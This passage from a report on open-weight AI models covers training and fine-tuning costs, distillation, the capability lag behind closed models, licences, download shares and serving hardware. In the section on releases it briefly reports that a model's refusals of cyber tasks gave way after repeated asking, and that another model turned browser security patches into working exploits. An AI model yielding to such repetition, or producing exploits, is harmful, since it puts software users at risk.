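All three companies spent most of the money on things other than final training runs, such as small-scale experiments, generating training data and training models they never released. For every dollar of final training, MiniMax spent more than $3 on other research compute and OpenAI more than $9. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, its $5.6 million final run would imply total research compute spending of $25 million to $58 million. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek has not published its total.

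The shares are rough estimates. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of the MiniMax estimate and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Z.ai's total leaves out the chips it owns. Some of each year's research is for models that come out later, so a year's whole budget isn't the cost of one model.

A latecomer might be able to skip much of this research by learning from others' results. If so, Denain and Wu point out, it should spend a larger share on final runs than a leader does. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of training on Claude's outputs on a large scale. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Even if copying saves a lot of money, MiniMax and Z.ai both still spent well over $100 million in a year on research compute. That is far less than the nearly $10 billion that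 Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, but far more than most start-ups can afford.

### Building on an open model

A developer can avoid most of these costs by starting from an open-weight model and training it further. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights using examples of the desired answers, which makes such answers more likely.

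Fine-tuning can be very cheap. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $14 at the $2 an hour that Epoch AI used for Grok 4. The resulting model did better than an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. But here too, the final run cost less than the work that preceded it. The team had first collected about 59,000 questions, used a Google model to write out the reasoning, and worked out which 1,000 to keep.

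A larger job costs more but is still inexpensive. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability to another model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 32 billion parameters on that output takes about 7.7 × 10^20 operations. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip rental prices and how fully developers use their chips, one pass through the data would cost about $900 to $4,300, excluding the cost of producing the data.

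Reinforcement learning usually costs more than fine-tuning because the model has to generate many long attempts for a program or another model to score. DeepScaleR (2025), a project led from the University of California, Berkeley, spent about $4,500 on 3,800 hours of computation with Nvidia's older A100 chips. It raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mathematics competition from 29 to 43 per cent. R1's $294,000 is a better guide to the cost for a large model, since R1 has 671 billion parameters.

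### What each budget buys

The table ranks budgets by what they could buy in late 2026. The ranges are rough, and the costs cover only computation, not salaries.

| Budget | Training from scratch | Building on an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, up to a few hundred dollars | A model like GPT-2, for about $70 | Fine-tuning a mid-sized model on 1,000 examples, for about $14 |
| University group, thousands to a few hundred thousand dollars | A specialised image or speech model of an older standard, for a few thousand | Reinforcement learning on a small model for $4,500 or, with a large grant, on a large one for about $294,000 |
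| Start-up, a few million to tens of millions | One final run like DeepSeek-V3's, for $5.6 million or less | Many rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on large models |
| Well-funded laboratory, hundreds of millions a year | A series of new models, as at MiniMax and Z.ai | Usually has its own base models |
| Leading laboratory, billions a year | Frontier models, at up to about $490 million for a final run | Usually has its own base models |

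The start-up's position has probably improved most since 2024. Even if efficiency only doubles each year, the bottom of Ho's range, matching V3 two years later would take a quarter of the original computation, or about $1.4 million at the same rent. But the start-up has to know in advance what will work, because it can't pay for many failed attempts. V3 was a leading open-weight model in December 2024, but a model that matched it would face much stronger competition now.

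A university group has less money but can sometimes make up for it with skill. *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. For general-purpose language models, though, most of what such a group can afford to do depends on having the weights of a model that someone else trained.

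### Does anyone else need to train from scratch?

If $14 or $4,500 is enough to adapt a strong model, it may not matter that few organisations can train one. A hospital that wants to sort its letters or a company that wants a model for its own software has no reason to repeat the most expensive stage of training. Developers already adapt existing models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper on China's open AI strategy, counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

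This is a good argument for users whose task is well within the range of an existing model, but it is weaker for anyone who wants abilities the model lacks. When DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen models of different sizes on R1's answers, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 73 per cent on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 80 per cent, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 29 per cent. DeepScaleR started from that smallest version and remained far behind R1 even after reinforcement learning. Further training can bring out and improve a model's abilities, but a weak or small base model limits the gains.

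More seriously, cheap adaptation depends on someone else paying for the base model. Alibaba trained the model behind DeepScaleR, DeepSeek fine-tuned it, and the Berkeley project's $4,500 paid only for the last step. Companies can also change their minds about releasing such models. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing for open release. By April 2026, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed at first and offer open versions "eventually", while Alibaba showed signs of moving towards closed releases. Baidu had gone the other way, giving up its commitment to closed models after R1 came out.

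If the main developers releasing model weights stopped doing so, people could still adapt the weights they already had cheaply, but they would not get better base models. A group of universities or a government might need a few million dollars for the final training run of a new base model at V3's level, and perhaps tens of millions for the research behind it, which a public project could afford. Keeping up with the best closed models would be much harder, because the cost of the best training runs is growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and few public research budgets grow nearly that fast.

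## How close are downloadable models to the best ones?

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. On a broad index of AI performance, it matched what the best closed model had achieved three months earlier. On other tests, open-weight models were at least six months behind. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it.

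### Measuring the lag

The simplest way to measure the gap is to count the days between the first time customers could use a closed model that scored at least as well and the publication of the open model's weights. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days earlier.

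By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026.

An open model's lag is smallest at release. Its score stays the same afterwards, so the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

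Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. An earlier Epoch AI study, published in October 2025, found an average lag of three months since the start of 2023.

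The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. When it required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index in April 2026, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). On central estimates, it was at least five months behind. But its plausible scores ranged from 148 to 159, so it may have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro, and under the looser rule it counts as level.

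Estimates of the lag for particular abilities are mostly longer than the general estimates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in mid-2026, compares how well downloadable models and the best ones can carry out cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results on cyber skills and on reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The table shows these alongside the general estimates and a spring 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks.

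| Test | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| General index, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| General index, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 3 |
| Nine public benchmarks | spring 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | spring 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| Cyber tasks, AISI | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Cyber tasks, AISI | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
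| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Cyber index, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates differ

The widest difference in the table is between public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up, and private ones. For those two rows, thresholds were set on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points. The lag at each threshold is the time between a closed model first passing it and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

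Open models probably do better on public tests because their developers tune them to those tests or fail to remove the questions from the training data. Companies with closed models may do this too, but they have more business customers to learn from and rely less on good benchmark scores to get noticed. Epoch AI thinks developers of open models tune harder to public benchmarks, and warns that its four-month figure may therefore be too low.

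When Amazon (2026) released Ergo, it published a comparison of models on public benchmarks and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training data. The scores below are out of 100.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public coding tasks | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, public | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
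| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beat both closed models on DeepSWE but was more than 20 points behind them on Amazon's private software tasks. Amazon chose those tasks, which is a reason to doubt Ergo's lead over Kimi, but Ergo also scored about 20 points below Opus 5.5 on them. Tuning to public tests can't fully explain why Kimi did better on DeepSWE, because Terminal-Bench Science is also public and the open models did badly on it.

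Private tests can also make open models look worse than they are. Testers often run an open model through an independent host so that its developer never sees the questions, and a faulty set-up at the host can lower the score without anyone noticing. Some "private" tests are less private for the developers of closed models. OpenAI, for example, has had access to part of FrontierMath. The true lag for ordinary work is therefore uncertain, but it is probably longer than four months.

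The gap also depends on the task. AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on company networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that one as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and because a model can stall either for lack of cyber skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. Open models were also far behind on Amazon's very long tasks.

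Even tests of the same skill can give different results. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. That beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Yet in October Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind on an index of cyber ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had also judged GLM-5.2 to be well below the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release.

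A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. Lyptus Research estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about 5.7 months on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder. Since 2024, the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete has doubled about every 5.7 months. Open models could therefore be limited to tasks about half as long as those the best closed models can complete.

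All these estimates leave out closed models that companies have built but not released. This doesn't matter to a business choosing between products, since it can't buy an unreleased model. But the lag behind the best models that companies have built is probably longer, by an unknown amount. Companies also release some models only to selected customers. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which Anthropic supplies only to organisations it has verified.

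### Is the lag shrinking?

Open models' lag behind the best models on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking since summer 2024. In June 2026 Dborin, the founder of an AI hosting company, fitted a line to that lag and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. That date became the title of Dborin (2026), *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Dborin didn't take the forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months over the same period. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind on another Artificial Analysis index.

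The other evidence on the trend is mixed. AISI found a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025, but warned that its results did not show whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

Comparing models released years apart is difficult because each benchmark suits the models of its time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to use one fixed set of benchmarks for all models. The best models of 2026 all do well on a test that was hard in 2024, so that test can't separate them, and a test from 2026 may be too hard to rank the models of 2024.

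Changes to an index can also change the measured gap. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index so that developers could no longer train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the new version and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The two articles appeared in the same month, but PYMNTS concluded that the gap had narrowed again, citing a financial research test on which Kimi beat GPT-6 Astra, while Tom's Hardware concluded that Chinese models were falling behind. A lag of three to ten months, depending on the test, fits the evidence better than either trend.

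### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Most developers of leading open-weight models have far less compute than the companies with the best models. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked how such developers could be only months behind, and whether they could ever catch up.

Developers with less compute might invent better methods. DeepSeek has done so, with a design that reduces the memory a model needs and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A shortage of compute also gives developers a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. But Ho doubts that they find improvements faster than the leaders do, because testing ideas takes compute too. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared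 with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The most important inventions of recent years, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing it. After OpenAI showed with o1 that reasoning models worked, several other developers built their own within months, some with several times less compute. Methods also spread when researchers change jobs and talk to each other. But a developer that learns a rival's method on the day of release must still train a model with it. If that takes three months, the rival has three more months to improve. The leaders can also copy, and openly published models make that easy. Copying hasn't removed the need for experiments either. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

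Ho considers distillation the most promising route. Strictly, this means training a model on the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to every possible next token, but outsiders usually see only the stronger model's answers and train on those. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing this with Claude through at least 10 million exchanges. At roughly 10,000 tokens each, that comes to 100 billion tokens, or 25 times the R1 output that DeepSeek used to train smaller models.

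The Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers show how much ability distillation can transfer. The table gives the percentage of questions they got right on two sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
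| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest model scored 84 per cent on MATH, but it scored only 34 per cent on GPQA, where guessing among the four possible answers would score 25. Ho finds that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. Results on one benchmark can therefore greatly overstate how much distillation improves a model's general abilities.

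Ho guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but the evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only 56 per cent of the time, but the small model does clearly worse on some benchmarks. If distillation reduced the compute a developer needed by three quarters, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold, which would help a lot but still leave the developer behind.

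Distillation has other limits. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities. Distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, and may be particularly weak at recalling facts. Developers also seem to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that can reason across many kinds of task. And distillation requires access to a stronger model, which its owner can restrict.

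Model owners have since begun to restrict distillation. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. A late November Reuters report, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed insiders who say better safeguards have slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot. Partly for this reason, Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. According to one of the insiders, Moonshot now distils Google's and Meta's models instead. In July Moonshot had denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, which it attributed to changes in the model's architecture.

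If the insiders are right, the lag has been so short partly because of distillation, and it should grow as safeguards improve. Tom's Hardware mentions a forecast that it could reach nine months, but nobody has yet measured a gap that long. It will be hard to tell what caused any increase, because on 19 November the United States began restricting the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad.

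### Who releases weights, and on what terms

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. Besides Moonshot and Z.ai, they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The American companies Amazon, Nvidia and Meta also release open-weight models, as does Mistral, which is French. OpenAI, whose main models are closed, released two small open-weight models in August 2025.

A model's licence determines what users may legally do with its weights. Under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which programmers have long used for ordinary software, anyone may use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that the company did not disclose the training data or the methods specific to that model. Tencent used Apache 2.0 for an August 2026 preview of its Hy4 model.

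Other licences limit what users may do or forbid commercial use. Epoch AI classifies the original DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted, but their successors, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, as unrestricted.

Companies usually expect something in return for giving away a model worth millions of dollars. Moonshot had too few computers to meet demand for Kimi K3, and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling it in July 2026. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run K3 on their own computers, so the model can spread much further than Moonshot could manage alone.

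Tencent and Amazon have cloud businesses. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a South Korean analysis, argues that Tencent cares less about charging for its model than about tying WeChat's services together and earning money from its cloud. Tencent even sells access to DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models. Amazon says customers asked for open weights so they could run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data, though many of them will presumably rent the hardware from Amazon.

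The Chinese state has its own reasons to welcome these releases. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) presents them as affordable technology for poorer countries and a challenge to a Western "oligopoly". People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) praises Kimi K3.1 Pro as the largest open model in the world. Both outlets belong to the state or the Communist Party, so these articles are good evidence of how Beijing wants others to see open release, but weaker evidence of why any particular company chose it.

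A company with any of these motives can still decide not to release its next model openly. Meta, long the best-known Western supporter of open release, launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. An open-weight version, Muse Spark Open, was available by December, but in Amazon's tests it solved only 28 per cent of the company's private software tasks, less than half as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

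Alibaba has published most of its models since at least mid-2024 while keeping the best ones closed. In August 2026 it seemed to change course when it promised the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which would have been the first open model in its top series. Three months later it launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model and, according to OhmyNews, announced no plan to open it.

Safety work can also delay a release. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company was holding back the weights until it had finished its safety work. The weights were available by October.

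### Whose models people download

Releasing a model doesn't mean anyone will want it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, records every download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the site's records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

Raw download counts are misleading because a lot of software fetches models automatically, often old ones that people no longer use. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download of a model per user per day, ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads, and in much of their analysis counted only downloads of models less than a year old. The table shows the resulting shares for the largest groups of developers.

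| Developer's origin | Share of downloads since 2020 | Share for models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with no known affiliation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Among the newer models, China has overtaken the United States in downloads, but individuals and online communities have a larger share than either country. The most popular source of newer models was the LM Studio community, with 16.4 per cent of downloads. It repackages other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. DeepSeek came second with 9.6 per cent.

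Many of these people adapt base models from large companies, so development may be less widely spread than it looks. Longpre and colleagues therefore repeated some of their analysis, crediting each download to the developer of the original model. They see signs that DeepSeek and Qwen may be starting a new concentration of power in the open-model market.

Later figures suggest that China's share has kept growing. Xinhua cites Hugging Face data in which Chinese models account for 41 per cent of downloads in the year to mid-2026. It also reports that Chinese language models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times in total. That is several times what Longpre and colleagues counted for all countries up to August 2025, though some of the difference probably comes from automatic downloads that they filtered out. Even after filtering, a download is evidence that someone obtained a model,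 but little evidence of what they did with it.

Longpre and colleagues also had annotators check 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. That year, for the first time, people downloaded open-weight models without disclosed data more often than fully open-source ones.

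Part of this fall may reflect a change in the kinds of models people want. The popular models of 2022 were mostly small ones for sorting and searching text or images, with an average of 217 million parameters, and their makers often trained them on well-known public datasets. The large chatbots and image generators that followed need far more data, and their developers have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose it. Whatever the cause, more of the models people download are now ones they can run and adapt but can't fully study or rebuild.

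### What a developer can't take back

A company with a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. People can copy the file, share it and run it on private machines that nobody monitors. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users with the weights can often undo this with further training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply.

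The risk from a released model can grow as people find new uses for it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Z.ai, the model's developer, can improve the safeguards in its next model, but it can't remove this ability from the copies people already have.

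The same permanence protects honest users. A hospital or university that has built its software around an open-weight model doesn't have to worry that the developer will change the model, raise its price or retire it, as the developer of a closed model can.

But users of an open-weight model still depend on its developer, or on a competitor, for a better one. Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, which could delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro would still do everything it does now, but if no better open-weight model had appeared by 1 July 2027, the lag would have grown from 64 days to about ten months.

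## What hardware does it take to run a downloaded model?

Memory is the main obstacle to running a downloaded model. A computer has to keep all the model's weights in fast memory, because it may need any of them for the next token. A good small model fits on a gaming graphics card that cost less than $2,500 in 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, needs eight of the newest data-centre chips or 32 older ones.

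### The memory rule

A simple sum gives the amount of memory:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 GB of memory. Quantisation means storing the weights less precisely, in fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the same model takes 16 GB. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, has 32 GB, so the 4-bit model fits with 16 GB to spare for working memory.

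A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so rounding a finished model's weights to 4 bits can make its answers worse. Developers can limit the damage by rounding the weights during training, so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. Moonshot AI trained an earlier model this way to run at 4 bits, and the company's *Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the memory saving as lossless. Its *Kimi K3* reports using the same approach for K3's later training stages.

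K3 therefore already comes at 4 bits, so users can't shrink it to a quarter of its size as they could a 16-bit model. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 TB at exactly 4 bits each, but the download is 1.56 TB, according to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). Part of the difference comes from a scaling factor that the format stores for every 32 weights. Moonshot also kept some parts of the model, listed in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, at higher precision. One outside project, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, tries to compress the model to 2.5 bits per weight. The weights would still take about 875 GB, and such coarse rounding usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

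Working memory holds intermediate results for the text that the model is handling, and in most designs it grows with every token. K3 needs about 27 KB per token on each chip, according to SGLang, a free program for running models on servers. A text of a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts, would take about 27 GB on every chip. Of K3's 93 layers, 69 keep a summary of fixed size instead of storing results for every token. If all 93 stored results for every token, the same text would take about 105 GB on every chip.

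### Why a mixture of experts still needs all that memory

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 896 small networks, called experts, and a router picks 16 of them to process each token. Two more experts process every token. K3 therefore uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, which cuts the computation about 27-fold compared with using them all.

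All 896 experts have to be in memory, because the router may pick different ones for the next token and fetching them from a disk each time would be far too slow. K3 therefore needs roughly as much computation per token as a 104-billion-parameter model, but as much memory as a 2.8-trillion-parameter one.

### What it costs to run Kimi K3

An H100, the Nvidia chip that many data centres bought in 2023 and 2024, has 80 GB of memory. Holding the 1,561 GB of weights alone therefore takes 20 chips. In practice, Hyperstack, which rents out chips, used 32 in four servers.

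The extra chips were necessary because the software splits each layer evenly across all the chips. K3's layers have 96 attention heads (parts that relate each token to earlier ones) and a width of 7,168, and the number of chips has to divide both. The largest number that does is 32, and the next largest is 16. With 16 chips, each would have to hold about 98 GB, more than an H100 can.

Hyperstack's test shows that a small team can at least try the model. Setting up the servers, downloading the weights and starting K3 took about 52 minutes and cost $55, and each further hour cost $64. These costs are based on a rate of $2 per chip-hour for spare capacity, which the company can take back at any time. The set-up reserved working memory for only about 140,000 tokens across all users, though K3 can handle a million in a single text.

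Renting 32 H100s on a one-year contract costs about $75 an hour, or $659,000 a year, at the March 2026 rate of $2.35 per chip-hour. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. vLLM is another free program for running models. Its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives eight of Nvidia's B300 chips as the simplest set-up, or 16 of the slightly older B200s, and its *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends two H200 servers, with 16 chips in total. The table combines these chip counts with the October 2026 prices that Nebius, a cloud company, charges customers without a long contract.

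| Chip | Number needed | Price per chip-hour | Cost per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32 | $4.50 | $144 | $1.26 million |
| H200 | 16 | $5.40 | $86 | $757,000 |
| B200 | 16 | $8.50 | $136 | $1.19 million |
| B300 | 8 | $9.50 | $76 | $666,000 |

The B300 is the most expensive chip to rent but the cheapest way to run K3. It should also be much faster. Hyperstack's H100s produced 5.8 tokens a second for a single user, roughly reading speed. vLLM reached 118 tokens a second on 16 GB300s, a closely related chip, and 370 with speculative decoding. Part of the gap comes from Hyperstack's basic set-up, which had slow connections between servers and no speculative decoding.

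### Why a shared copy is so much cheaper

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. Hyperstack's private copy produced 14 tokens a second in total, or about 50,000 an hour, when handling four requests at once. At $64 an hour, that is roughly $1,270 per million tokens.

A well-tuned private copy costs much less, but still more than Moonshot's service. On eight GB300s, vLLM reached 331 tokens a second for one user with speculative decoding. If eight B300s were as fast, a user who kept them constantly busy would pay about $64 per million tokens at Nebius's prices. A user who ran them one hour in ten would pay ten times as much per token, because idle chips cost the same to rent.

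A host can charge less because it serves many people at once. To produce one token for one user, the chips must read at least 52 GB of weights from memory, which takes up most of the time. If several users are waiting for a token, the chips can read a weight once and use it for all of them. Each extra user then adds little to the cost until the chips run out of computing speed or working memory.

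A mixture-of-experts model needs more simultaneous users before they can share each read of its weights. Each token uses 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, so with 56 users each expert has an average of one token to process. With 560 users it has ten, and a single read of its weights serves all ten. A popular host can generate that much traffic, but a company with a handful of staff can't.

Large hosts have a further advantage because they can spread the experts over many chips. According to vLLM, this raises total output, while the arrangement that gives each user the fastest answers leaves less room for serving other users. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, eight times the minimum.

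Running a private copy saves money only with heavy, steady use. Eight B300s cost $1,824 a day at Nebius's prices, enough to buy about 120 million output tokens from Moonshot. An organisation that uses much less than that needs another reason to run its own copy, such as confidential data or a wish to modify the model. But someone who already owns a gaming card can run a small model and pay only for electricity.

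### What fits on a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single RTX 5090 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's general index in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, released less than eight months earlier, had scored 52.

Epoch AI warned that tuning to benchmarks may hide a longer lag in ordinary use, especially for small models. One example in its data is Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which has only about 4 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone. It scored 61 per cent on the GPQA Diamond science questions, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, it scored 52 per cent and o1-mini scored 74.

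The finding may no longer hold, since Epoch AI's data stop in August 2025 and the best open-weight models have since become far too large for consumer cards. DeepSeek-R1 had 671 billion parameters, and K3 has more than four times as many. In 2026, the strongest open-weight models were three to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. To still be within a year of the frontier, a model that fits on a consumer card would have to be only a few months behind open models dozens of times its size. Distillation might make that possible on some benchmarks, but it transfers broad knowledge less well. Settling the question would require a new comparison with 2026 models.

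### Chips and memory have become more expensive

Until late 2025, renting a chip became cheaper almost every year. According to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a one-year contract for an H100 typically cost $2.70 to $3.40 per chip-hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. Most people in the industry expected the price to keep falling as newer chips arrived.

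Instead it rose. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the one-year price went from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40 per cent. From February to April, H100s without a contract were sold out. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and arranges some rentals itself, so it gains from interest in a shortage, but other sources also found rising prices:

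- Figures from Silicon Data, reported in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), put the H100 at just under $2 in January and close to $3 by August.
- Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites increases since January of 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the B200 and 160 per cent for the H200.
- Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports.

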